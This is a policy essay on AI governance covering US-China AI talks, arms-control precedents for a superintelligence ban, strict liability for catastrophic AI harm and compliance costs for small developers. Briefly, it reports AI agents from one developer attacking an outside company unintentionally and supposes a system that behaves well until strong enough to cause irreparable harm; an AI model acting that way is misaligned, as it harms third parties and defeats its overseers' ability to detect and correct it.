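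In September the two governments nonetheless agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would also cover methods of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

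Bessent said in an interview that Trump and Xi, when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xi and President Biden had agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the new agreement extends that idea to other major military operations. Neither side has explained how it will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Bessent also said that American laboratories must keep their lead because this is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

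An incident channel is a modest achievement, as were the first steps in nuclear diplomacy. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly they exchanged messages, and the non-proliferation treaty followed five years later. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for getting into the habit of talking before an emergency. But neither the hotline nor the AI channel required countries to give up any weapons.

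The gap in computing power between the United States and China makes a bigger bargain difficult. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. A country so far ahead has less reason to stop, and the one behind may suspect that an agreement would keep it behind. The Soviet Union made a similar complaint about the Baruch Plan in 1946. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, when the Soviets had roughly caught up.

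The gap is less reassuring if the limit is 10^25 operations. Epoch put Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts in September. Even if it contained only H100s, at 1.4 kilowatts each, it would have about 675,000 chips. Seven per cent of them, about 47,000, could perform 10^25 operations in six days.

### Nine nuclear states instead of 25

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. Today there are nine: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The best evidence that non-proliferation works is that this number is so much lower than he feared.

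The treaty was not the only reason that few countries built nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan could rely on American protection, and many countries that were able to build a bomb had no pressing reason to. But the treaty gave the United States good grounds for pressuring countries that did have a reason. Taiwan signed it, secretly worked towards a weapon anyway, and stopped under American pressure in 1988.

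South Africa built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Inspectors then used its production records to check that it had accounted for the uranium. A country that renounced an AI model could not offer the same proof, because it could wipe every disk in front of the inspectors and still keep a hidden copy.

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, withdrew in 2003 and now has roughly 50 warheads, despite years of sanctions. The bargain among the remaining members is also under strain, and the treaty's review conferences in 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document.

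Keeping the number of nuclear states to nine is still a considerable success, because the world can survive a few failures. India and Pakistan, for example, have both had nuclear weapons for decades without using them. If the bill's sponsors are right about superintelligence, the world might not survive even one failure, so a system that let four extra countries through would be far from good enough.

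### Bans on a whole class

Supporters of a ban can reply that the nuclear treaty was the wrong precedent to choose, because it lets some members keep nuclear weapons. Other agreements prohibit an entire class of weapon for every member.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, is the most successful weapons ban. By July 2023, its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes, under international inspection. Syria, however, used chemical weapons after joining in 2013. Most armies had come to regard poison gas as a poor weapon against a prepared enemy, so they lost little by giving it up.

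The Biological Weapons Convention is a closer parallel to AI in one important respect, because biological weapons, like AI, depend on equipment with ordinary uses. The same tanks can grow bacteria for a weapon or a vaccine. The convention opened for signature in 1972 with no provision for routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed at once, and within about two years had set up Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation that developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. The wider Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people.

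In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed it. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

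This counts against a superintelligence ban without inspections. The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention and then broke it for most of two decades, and outsiders could not tell that a fatal accident had come from its weapons programme. A defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, exposed the programme, which supports verification researchers' emphasis on whistleblowers. But he defected about 15 years after Biopreparat, the organisation that ran much of the programme, was set up, and AI developers would need far less time to build a banned system.

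Human cloning seems a more promising precedent, but the bans on it have been easy to keep. Dozens of countries have banned the cloning of babies since the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996, and nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned one, though the United Nations has passed only a non-binding declaration. Cloning was difficult, with Dolly the only success from 277 reconstructed eggs, and a cloned baby would bring its maker neither military power nor much money. Editing the genes of embryos was easier, and in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited. A Chinese court jailed him for three years.

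Bans on a whole class of technology have lasted best where few people badly wanted what they prohibited. Many people would badly want superintelligence. Banning all of it would be a clearer and fairer rule than the nuclear treaty, but it wouldn't make cheating easier to detect or less tempting.

### Whether development would move abroad

Critics of the Sanders-Casar bill say that without a treaty it would only shift development to other countries. Casar reportedly answered that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments. That is a fair argument for binding rules, but it does not address what developers in China would do. Sanders came closer to answering the critics when he said that if the industry's leaders "acknowledge they are losing control", it would be irresponsible to let them go further. This bears on the criticism because a country would gain nothing by being the first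 to build a system that nobody could control.

Part of the objection is that American companies would leave. Researchers sometimes move to escape restrictions. Roger Pedersen, a leading stem-cell scientist, left San Francisco for Cambridge in England in 2001, when the American government was limiting funding for embryo research. Moving would be harder for a frontier developer, which needs tens of thousands of chips rather than just a laboratory. The American government can refuse to license the export of those chips to some countries. The bill's ban on funding would also make it hard for a company to keep its American investors if it left. Companies with large data centres abroad could move more easily, and the bill's effect on them would depend largely on whether courts applied the ban to their foreign subsidiaries.

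The other worry, which is harder to answer, is that foreign rivals would overtake companies that stayed in the United States and complied. If a Chinese developer needed about six months to catch up, as Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025, a two-year American pause could give China the lead for 18 months. China's shortage of chips might delay that, as might the pause itself, because Chinese developers learn partly from the outputs of American models, which would stop improving. But neither would hold China back indefinitely, and the pause has no fixed end.

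*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that an agreement with China may be unnecessary if the United States can preserve its lead through strong export controls and very strong protection for model weights. The United States could then use part of that lead to pause for safety work. The pause would need to be much shorter than the lead, and the bill contains no such limit.

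A pause conditional on other countries' restraint would be a better answer than the Sanders-Casar pause, which would apply whatever other countries did. On 15 September Casar called for an end to the AI arms race, and Common Dreams introduced its report, *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026), with a line adapted from a speech Kennedy gave in June 1963: "we all still breathe the same air". In that speech Kennedy promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. The partial test ban treaty followed eight weeks later.

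Congress could copy Kennedy's condition by letting the pause lapse if American intelligence agencies found that another country had trained a model using more than an agreed amount of computation. The agencies could not reliably detect a training run of 10^25 operations, but they would have a much better chance at 10^27, because such a run would occupy 100,000 H100s for nearly ten months, at one or more sites drawing about 140 megawatts in all. A limit that high would let everyone, including American companies, train models with up to a hundred times as much computation as the bill would allow.

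## Strict liability for catastrophic harm

The ARCH model bill would make frontier developers pay for a catastrophe no matter how careful they had been. Accident law, by contrast, normally requires victims to show that somebody did something wrong.

### Negligence, defective products and strict liability

Suppose a hacker uses a company's AI model to wreck the transformers of a regional electricity grid, and does $2 billion of damage.

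In a negligence claim, the grid's owners would have to prove that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the damage. American judges often explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A person is careless if the burden of a precaution (B) is smaller than the probability of the accident it would prevent (P) multiplied by the loss (L):

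B < P × L

If better filters would have cut the yearly chance of the attack by 1 in 1,000, they would have prevented $2 million of expected damage. A company that refused to install them would be negligent if they cost $1 million but not if they cost $3 million, in which case the grid's owners would bear the loss. The owners would need the company's own test results even to argue negligence. Even so, an article in Lawfare, a website on law and security, argues that the threat of large judgments and costly settlements can push developers towards safer practices.

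Under product liability, a manufacturer must pay for harm from a product that left the factory with a flaw, had an unsafe design or lacked a proper warning. It is liable for a factory flaw however careful it was. For designs, though, most American states ask whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer, which makes the test similar to negligence. Courts are unsure whether an AI model is a product at all, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026). The institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a companion to the ARCH model bill, would settle this by declaring frontier models to be products and their developers manufacturers, but victims would still have to prove a defect.

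Under strict liability, the grid's owners would only have to prove that the model caused the damage. That could still be hard, because the company could argue that the hacker would have succeeded without the model, and the best evidence would be in the company's records or on the hacker's laptop.

### Reservoirs and explosives

The doctrine comes from the English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). In about 1860 John Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, hired engineers to build a reservoir, and the water burst through disused shafts into Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands had not been careless himself, but the House of Lords held him liable on the principle that people who bring something onto their land that is likely to do harm if it escapes are responsible for the damage if it does. English judges have since narrowed the rule so much that claims rarely succeed. American courts have applied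 it more widely, especially against companies that use explosives.

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, summarises the case law in volumes called Restatements, which courts often follow but don't have to. Each has defined the category differently:

- The first (1938) covered "ultrahazardous" activities, which carry a serious risk that even the utmost care can't eliminate and which are not in common usage.
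- The second (1977) changed the name to "abnormally dangerous" and told judges to weigh six factors, including the activity's location and its value to the community.
- The third (2010) asks whether the activity creates a highly significant and foreseeable risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and whether it is uncommon.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) compares frontier AI to blasting, storing explosives and handling toxic chemicals. Without a statute, a court might not accept the comparison. Few companies train frontier models, but the commentary to the third Restatement treats electricity and gas supply as common even where a single company provides it, because the wires and pipes reach nearly every building. A developer with hundreds of millions of users could argue against strict liability on the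 same ground. It could also cite a 1990 decision by the federal judge Richard Posner about a tank car that leaked a toxic chemical near Chicago. Posner refused to hold the shipper strictly liable, because ordinary care in maintaining the car would have prevented the leak.

Victims of a misused model would have a good precedent. In the 1970s, thieves broke into an explosives storage site near Anchorage and blew it up to hide the theft, damaging buildings up to two miles away. Alaska's Supreme Court held the companies responsible for the site strictly liable in 1978, even though criminals had caused the explosion, because such an event could be expected where explosives are stored. Courts would face much the same issue if a terrorist carried out an attack with a chatbot's help.

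A statute would avoid these arguments, and lawyers proposed one well before the ARCH model bill. In a statement to a Senate forum, Mackenzie Arnold recommended strict liability for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Congress had already created strict liability for releasing hazardous chemicals into the environment.

### What counts as a catastrophe

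The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* applies when an AI model causes any of the following:

- the deaths of 100 or more people
- substantial physical injury or illness to 500 or more
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage.

Deaths and injuries can come from a single event or be totaled over any 12 months across all of a developer's models. Property damage is also totaled over 12 months. Totaling harm this way makes the bill broader than its name suggests. If lawyers could show that a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users had caused 100 suicides or fatal medical mistakes in a year, its developer would be strictly liable for all of them, even though no single event was a catastrophe. The developer would no doubt dispute the cause of each death.

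The death threshold also means that families would have to prove negligence or a defect if 99 people died, but not if 100 did. The infrastructure test has no number, so a court would have to decide what "significant" means. The Hugging Face break-in would probably not have qualified under any of the four tests.

The institute's summary describes a narrower bill than the one it drafted. According to the summary, the bill covers only models "trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOPs" (computing operations). In the bill itself, the threshold applies to the developer. A company that conducts one training run of that size is strictly liable for any of its models, including smaller ones, that can work in at least two areas of thinking and could cause a catastrophe. The requirement that a model could cause a catastrophe will rarely help a defendant, since a model that has caused one was evidently capable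 of it.

The bill also declares frontier development abnormally dangerous without requiring catastrophic harm, although the summary describes it as ultra-hazardous "only when" a model causes such harm. Because the bill preserves every other claim available under state law, someone with a $50,000 loss could cite that declaration in asking a court to apply ordinary common-law strict liability. To prevent this, the institute would need to add a sentence to the bill.

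The figure of 10^26 is in square brackets to show that each state can choose its own. At the rental price used earlier, a run of that size costs about $210 million, so the bill is very unlikely to cover small developers unless a state picks a much lower number.

### Who pays and who is exempt

Liability under the ARCH model bill is "joint and several" for every frontier developer in the chain of development, so victims can collect the full amount from any of them. Suppose one frontier developer builds a model, a second turns it into an agent, and the agent does $10 billion of damage. The victims can sue the first developer for the full $10 billion. If a court attributes 30% of the harm to the second, the first can recover $3 billion from the second, but it recovers nothing if the second is bankrupt.

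If the second company is a start-up that has never trained a model with anywhere near 10^26 operations, the bill exempts it. The first developer would then owe the whole $10 billion under the bill, even if the start-up had stripped out the model's safety training. Victims could still sue the start-up under ordinary negligence law. The bill also exempts cloud providers, suppliers of data and tools, ordinary users, accredited universities, and businesses that deploy or resell a model or build it into their own products, as long as a frontier developer doesn't control them.

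For open-weight models, the developer is liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release, including those caused by modified versions. This gives developers a reason not to release the weights. Victims have six years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the injury, so a case could begin 11 years after the release. The rule refers to a "high-capability AI model", a term the bill does not define.

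The bill also voids contracts that make customers cover a developer's liability or that force victims into arbitration. According to the institute, developers routinely use such contracts to push responsibility onto smaller firms that can't test or fix the underlying model. LawAI, a legal think-tank, had earlier urged Congress to adopt joint and several liability and to consider limits on these indemnities.

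Read literally, the ban on indemnities is much too broad because it covers liability insurance. It voids any provision requiring "a person other than a frontier AI developer" to indemnify or defend a developer against liability under the bill, which is what a liability insurer agrees to do. A judge would probably conclude that the legislature did not intend to ban insurance, but insurers may not want to sell large policies without more certainty.

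### Why strict liability affects how much developers do

The economist Steven Shavell compared the two rules in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Both can give a company reason to take proper care. But under negligence, a company that takes proper care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to consider them when deciding how much of the activity to do. Under strict liability, it pays for those accidents too.

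Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release a new agent that would earn it $25 million. Releasing the agent without precautions would create $50 million of expected harm. Spending $10 million on precautions would reduce that to $20 million, so reasonable care clearly requires them.

| | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $25 million | $25 million |
| Precautions | −$10 million | −$10 million |
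| Expected damages the developer pays | 0 | −$20 million |
| Developer's expected result | $15 million | −$5 million |

Under negligence, the developer releases the agent and other people bear $20 million of expected harm, while under strict liability it doesn't release the agent. Under either rule, it would release an agent that earned $40 million. The same reasoning applies to how many copies a company runs, or how many risky experiments it does in its own laboratory, which a court would find hard to second-guess.

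The corresponding weakness in Shavell's result is that strict liability gives potential victims less reason to limit their own exposure. This hardly matters for the worst cases, such as an engineered virus, because the public can do little to protect itself. It matters more for the businesses that deploy AI, which the ARCH model bill exempts. A hospital that lets an AI agent control its ventilators has a lot of influence over what can go wrong, and only ordinary law would make it careful.

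Opponents say that strict liability would inhibit innovation. LawAI regards this as the strongest argument against it, and replies that developers would only be paying for the harm they cause. That reply is incomplete, because developers may not collect all the benefit they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators keep only about 2% of the value their innovations create, and that nearly all the rest goes to customers. If that is even roughly true of AI, a company that pays for all the harm and collects little of the benefit will turn down some projects that are good for society. Governments could correct this by subsidising useful research, which seems better than excusing developers from paying for harm, but the ARCH model bill contains no subsidy.

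### Companies that can't pay

Shavell's result also depends on the company being able to pay. A defendant is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to cover the damages a court could award. The most a company can lose is everything it has, so its expected yearly payment is:

probability of the catastrophe × the smaller of the harm and the company's assets

Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $50 billion of harm. The expected harm is $5 million a year. A company with $1 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so its expected cost is only $100,000 a year.

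| Company's assets | Expected yearly payment | Share of the expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $1,000 | 0.02% |
| $1 billion | $100,000 | 2% |
| $10 billion | $1 million | 20% |
| $50 billion or more | $5 million | 100% |

A safety measure that removed the risk for $1 million a year would benefit society far more than it cost. The company with $50 billion would pay for it, but the company with $1 billion would be better off taking the risk.

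Without compulsory insurance, then, strict liability costs rich companies the most. In proportion to assets, however, the burden is the same for the first four company sizes in the table, at least up to $50 billion, because each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing everything. Companies with fewer assets have a financial reason to prevent less of the harm, so the rule could even move dangerous work towards companies with little to lose. The ARCH model bill limits one way of doing this by making a parent company that manages its subsidiary's AI work liable along with the subsidiary, though passive investors are not liable.

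A developer's high valuation may not help victims much either. In May 2026 Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* noted that Anthropic was reportedly about to raise money at a valuation of $900 billion. Such a valuation rests mostly on future profits, and investors might expect little profit from a company whose model had just caused thousands of deaths. No developer could pay in full for a catastrophe costing $10 trillion.

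The usual remedy is to make companies buy insurance, as most American states do with drivers. The insurer then has a reason to inspect the company and charge it more for taking risks. But LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) points out that insurance rules don't work if companies are not really liable, because the policies no longer reflect the risk. The ARCH model bill creates the liability but doesn't require insurance.

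If a legislature also required AI companies to insure against catastrophic harm, the burden would shift towards small companies. An insurer covering an expected loss of $5 million might charge $10 million a year, because it is uncertain about the risk and would have to hold capital against it. That premium would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year, but twice the revenue of one that takes in $5 million. A well-informed insurer would charge much less for a small company's harmless model, but insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on. Some are trying to avoid covering AI, and in January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. A legislature could instead require cover only from companies whose models pass a danger threshold, and scale the amount of cover to the model's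 abilities.

### How nuclear law solved the same problem

In the 1950s American companies were unwilling to build nuclear power stations, because one accident could bankrupt them and private insurers would cover only a fraction of the possible damage. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. The act was supposed to last ten years, but Congress has kept renewing it, most recently in 2024, and it now runs until the end of 2065.

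The Act pays victims in two layers. The operator of each large power station must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors contribute afterwards, up to about $166 million per reactor, including a 5% surcharge for claims and legal costs. With 95 reactors in the pool, the total is:

$0.5 billion + 95 × $0.166 billion ≈ $16.3 billion

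The operators pay at most about $25 million per reactor each year, so the full amount could take more than six years to collect.

The operator's insurance also covers anyone else who might be liable, such as the reactor's designer, so claims go to one place. (In many other countries, victims can sue only the operator.) After a serious release of radiation, operators must give up most of their usual defences, so victims don't have to prove fault. The ARCH model bill directs liability to frontier developers in a similar way, but it has no pool, no compulsory insurance and no cap.

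The cap is controversial. Operators owe nothing above $16.3 billion, and the Act requires Congress only to do whatever it decides is necessary to compensate the public. Congress could spend taxpayers' money or charge the industry more, but victims would bear any loss it left uncovered. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 1978. In the $50 billion catastrophe above, victims and taxpayers would bear the $33.7 billion over the cap, about two thirds of the harm, unless Congress charged the industry more.

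Price-Anderson has been tested only lightly so far. Insurers paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and no accident has ever required the second layer of coverage.

Japanese law set no cap on liability, so Tepco, the operator of the Fukushima nuclear power station, was strictly liable for all damages from the 2011 disaster. Tepco couldn't pay them, so the government provided the money through a special fund and took control of the company. Compensation has since passed 11 trillion yen, roughly $70 billion, which Tepco and other power companies are repaying over decades. Unlimited liability kept the industry paying for longer than the American cap would have, but the government still had to provide the money first.

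A similar pool for AI would have far fewer members. If there were ten frontier developers, each would have to promise about $1.6 billion to match the second nuclear layer. A proposal in Lawfare would make frontier companies jointly liable for whatever part of a catastrophe exceeded the responsible company's means. It is modeled on the state associations that pay claims when an insurer fails. Each developer would then have a financial interest in its rivals' safety, but also in keeping out poorer rivals whose liabilities it might have to cover.

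### Weil's punitive damages

Insurance and pools cannot cover a catastrophe too large for anyone to pay for, or one that left no courts to order payment. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed a way around this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could have done far worse, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk the developer took, so the developer would pay for that risk before a catastrophe happened.

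Suppose a system has a 1 in 100 chance each year of an accident that does $10 million of damage, and a 1 in a million chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $10 million a year. To make the developer bear that cost through the smaller accidents, the court would divide by their probability:

$10 million ÷ 0.01 = $1 billion

So the developer would pay $10 million in compensation and another $1 billion in punitive damages. If it expected this, it would have reason to spend up to $10 million a year to prevent the catastrophe.

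The American Constitution is an obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will seldom be acceptable, and the award above is 100 times the compensation. In 2007 it added that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case, and Weil's damages concern people who have not been harmed. Courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement Weil would change. A legislature could make the scheme more likely to survive a constitutional challenge by prescribing the calculation in a statute, or by charging the developer a fee payable to the state.

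Estimating the chance of catastrophe is a harder problem. If it is 1 in 100 million rather than 1 in a million, the punitive award falls from $1 billion to $10 million, and expert witnesses could easily disagree by that much. The method also depends on small accidents happening first. A system that behaved perfectly until it was strong enough to do irreparable harm would never produce a near miss to sue over, and developers would have a new financial reason to hide the near misses that did occur. Cristian Trout, a researcher on AI insurance, suggested in 2024 that the government should insure these risks and charge developers a compulsory fee based on the risk of their work. Someone would still have to estimate that risk, but an agency could do so every year without waiting for an accident.

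Weil's idea is most useful when a system has already done visible damage and juries can see how it might have been worse. He has worked with lawmakers in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability, according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026).

### Liability in Congress

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and were still seeking advice on the bill's text, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The outline combines safety rules for frontier developers with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties,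 according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026).

That clause fits the Hugging Face break-in well, since OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company though no one at OpenAI wanted them to. Under it, Hugging Face could claim for a loss of any size, whereas the ARCH model bill would give it nothing below the catastrophic thresholds. But a terrorist's deliberate use of a model to design a weapon is arguably not an "unintended action" of the model, and the ARCH model bill deals with that case much more clearly. A state could have both, because the federal bill would let states adopt stronger protections.

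An older Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would apply product liability to AI. Josh Hawley and the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin introduced it on 30 September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue developers and deployers in federal court, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* explains that the classification is also meant to stop companies from claiming the immunity that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives websites for what their users post.

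The AI LEAD Act has no computing threshold and no minimum harm, so it would apply to a two-person start-up whose chatbot injured one customer. The text published by the Senate Judiciary Committee defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates an AI system, even for personal purposes, though this doesn't make every user liable for every accident. The AI LEAD Act is more worrying for small developers than the ARCH model bill, which exempts users and small firms.

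Two bills from October 2026 are narrower. One, from Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The other, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

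### The Illinois bill to shield developers

In April 2026 OpenAI was supporting Illinois Senate Bill 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which would have done nearly the reverse of the ARCH model bill. Senator Bill Cunningham had introduced it in February. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million of computing. If such a model caused a "critical harm", the developer would not be liable as long as it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

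The Illinois bill defined critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The ARCH model bill uses almost the same numbers to opposite effect, making a developer liable without proof of carelessness once 100 people have died. The Illinois bill could have shielded a merely careless developer once there were 100 victims, even though the developer would have been fully exposed to negligence claims if there had been 99.

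A developer that ignored its safety protocol before releasing a model would have lost the shield, so Munis slightly overstates the problem in reporting that the bill had no way of enforcing the protocol. But the protocol had to contain only a "high-level summary" of the company's own procedures, and the bill set no minimum standard for them. A developer could also skip the paperwork for a new model if it foresaw no material difference from one it had already evaluated.

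Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the bill set the bar "very low", because the law on highly dangerous activities typically ignores the defendant's state of mind. Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

OpenAI changed its position within weeks. In written testimony in May, its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer said the company did not support the liability shield and had backed the bill because it contributed to a common national approach. She said OpenAI had been "silent" on the shield and that some people had mistaken this for an endorsement. The mistake was understandable, because the shield was the bill's central provision and, as Transformer reported, the bill's sponsor had described it as "an initiative of OpenAI". OpenAI later published a federal blueprint that endorsed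 liability for severe harm without a blanket shield, but only as a principle, according to a critique by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

The bill never left committee. The Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May after four deadline extensions, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page, and it will lapse when the current legislature ends in January 2027. Illinois adopted Senate Bill 315 instead, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. It passed almost unanimously, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July, according to CBS News' *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers*. The new law requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and, from 2028, undergo independent audits. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $3 million per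 violation, so people injured by a model in Illinois will still have to rely on negligence and product liability.

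## Whether small developers would pay more than large ones

Opponents of AI regulation often say that rules aimed at the largest companies hurt the smallest. Investors have made this argument most loudly. In a June 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that some of the executives asking for AI rules stood to gain from them, because licences would protect their companies from start-ups. He compared these executives to the bootleggers in the economist Bruce Yandle's story of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists in the American South supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers supported them because they sold the illegal alternative.

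In 2024 more than 100 start-ups signed a letter organised by the start-up investor Y Combinator against California's SB 1047, an early attempt to regulate frontier models. Engine, a start-up association, has complained similarly about state privacy laws, each of which adds to its members' legal bills. Jeremy Howard, who runs a small AI laboratory and gives away much of its software, warned that restricting general-purpose models would concentrate power in the few companies able to comply. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think-tank, has made a similar argument about licensing.

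Most of them developed the argument to oppose proposals that came before the Sanders-Casar bill. They also have interests at stake. Y Combinator makes money when its start-ups grow, and Howard's laboratory builds on other developers' open-weight models. Andreessen Horowitz campaigns for what it calls "Little Tech", but it has invested in OpenAI and xAI as well as in smaller companies. In August 2025 the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to spend on opposing strict AI laws.

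The argument that the bills would burden small developers more than large ones could still be right, but it depends on three premises: that complying costs roughly the same whatever a company's size, that the rules apply to small developers at all, and that large companies can absorb the costs, influence the rules or even profit from the rules.

### Costs that don't shrink with the company

Suppose that complying with a law costs every developer $2 million a year for lawyers, testers and secure record-keeping. That is 4% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 million and 0.004% for one that takes in $50 billion, so the smaller company's burden is a thousand times heavier relative to its revenue.

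Compliance costs are only partly fixed. A company with 20 models has more to test than a company with one, and a more capable model takes longer to test. But a company must bear some costs almost in full for its first product. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, a team led by the think-tank CEPS estimated that a company building a high-risk AI system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 setting up a quality management system from scratch, and about €71,000 a year maintaining it. For a company with annual revenue of €1 million, the set-up alone would take 19% to 33% of that revenue. CEPS later complained that critics were applying these figures to companies that already had a quality management system, for which the extra cost would be much lower.

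The best evidence on whether regulation costs small companies more than large ones comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that took effect in May 2018. It applies to companies of every size that handle Europeans' personal data, with only minor relief for small ones.

The economists Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law drove out about a third of the available apps, and that launches of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Many of the apps that left had few users, so the missing launches probably matter more. They estimated that the law would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third, not counting any gain in privacy.

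The study had no clean group of unaffected apps for comparison, because the law affected almost every app on sale in Europe at once. Google also tightened its technical requirements for new apps in August 2018, which may account for some of the decline. A count of apps does not show directly whether small companies suffered more than large ones.

Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg came closer to measuring that by tracking more than 27,000 leading websites' use of outside suppliers of advertising, analytics and other web technology. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the websites' use of these suppliers for European visitors fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, particularly those belonging to Google and Facebook, and market concentration rose by 17% on the usual index, which adds up the squares of the companies' market shares. That is like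 going from ten companies of equal size to between eight and nine.

However, both changes had largely disappeared by the end of 2018, except among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely. Websites may have dropped suppliers in a panic and then restored them when few fines followed. A law with a 20-year prison term would probably cause a longer panic.

Using data on companies in 61 countries, Chinchih Chen, Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente estimated that the GDPR reduced the profits of exposed companies by 8% on average and their sales by 2%. Small technology companies lost almost twice as much profit as the average, while the largest technology companies lost little or nothing. The researchers inferred each company's exposure from how much its industry sold to the European Union, so the study shows a pattern across industries but not what any one company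 spent on compliance.

Francesco Trebbi and Miao Ben Zhang used the jobs people did at each American workplace to estimate that complying with government rules took an average of 1.34% of payroll between 2002 and 2014. The share was highest at workplaces with around 500 employees and lower at both smaller and larger ones. If compliance costs were simply fixed, the smallest workplaces would have had the highest share. They didn't, probably because many American rules exempt small employers or are mostly not enforced against them. Fixed costs are therefore real, but they hurt small companies only when a law applies to them.

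### Which clauses reach a small developer

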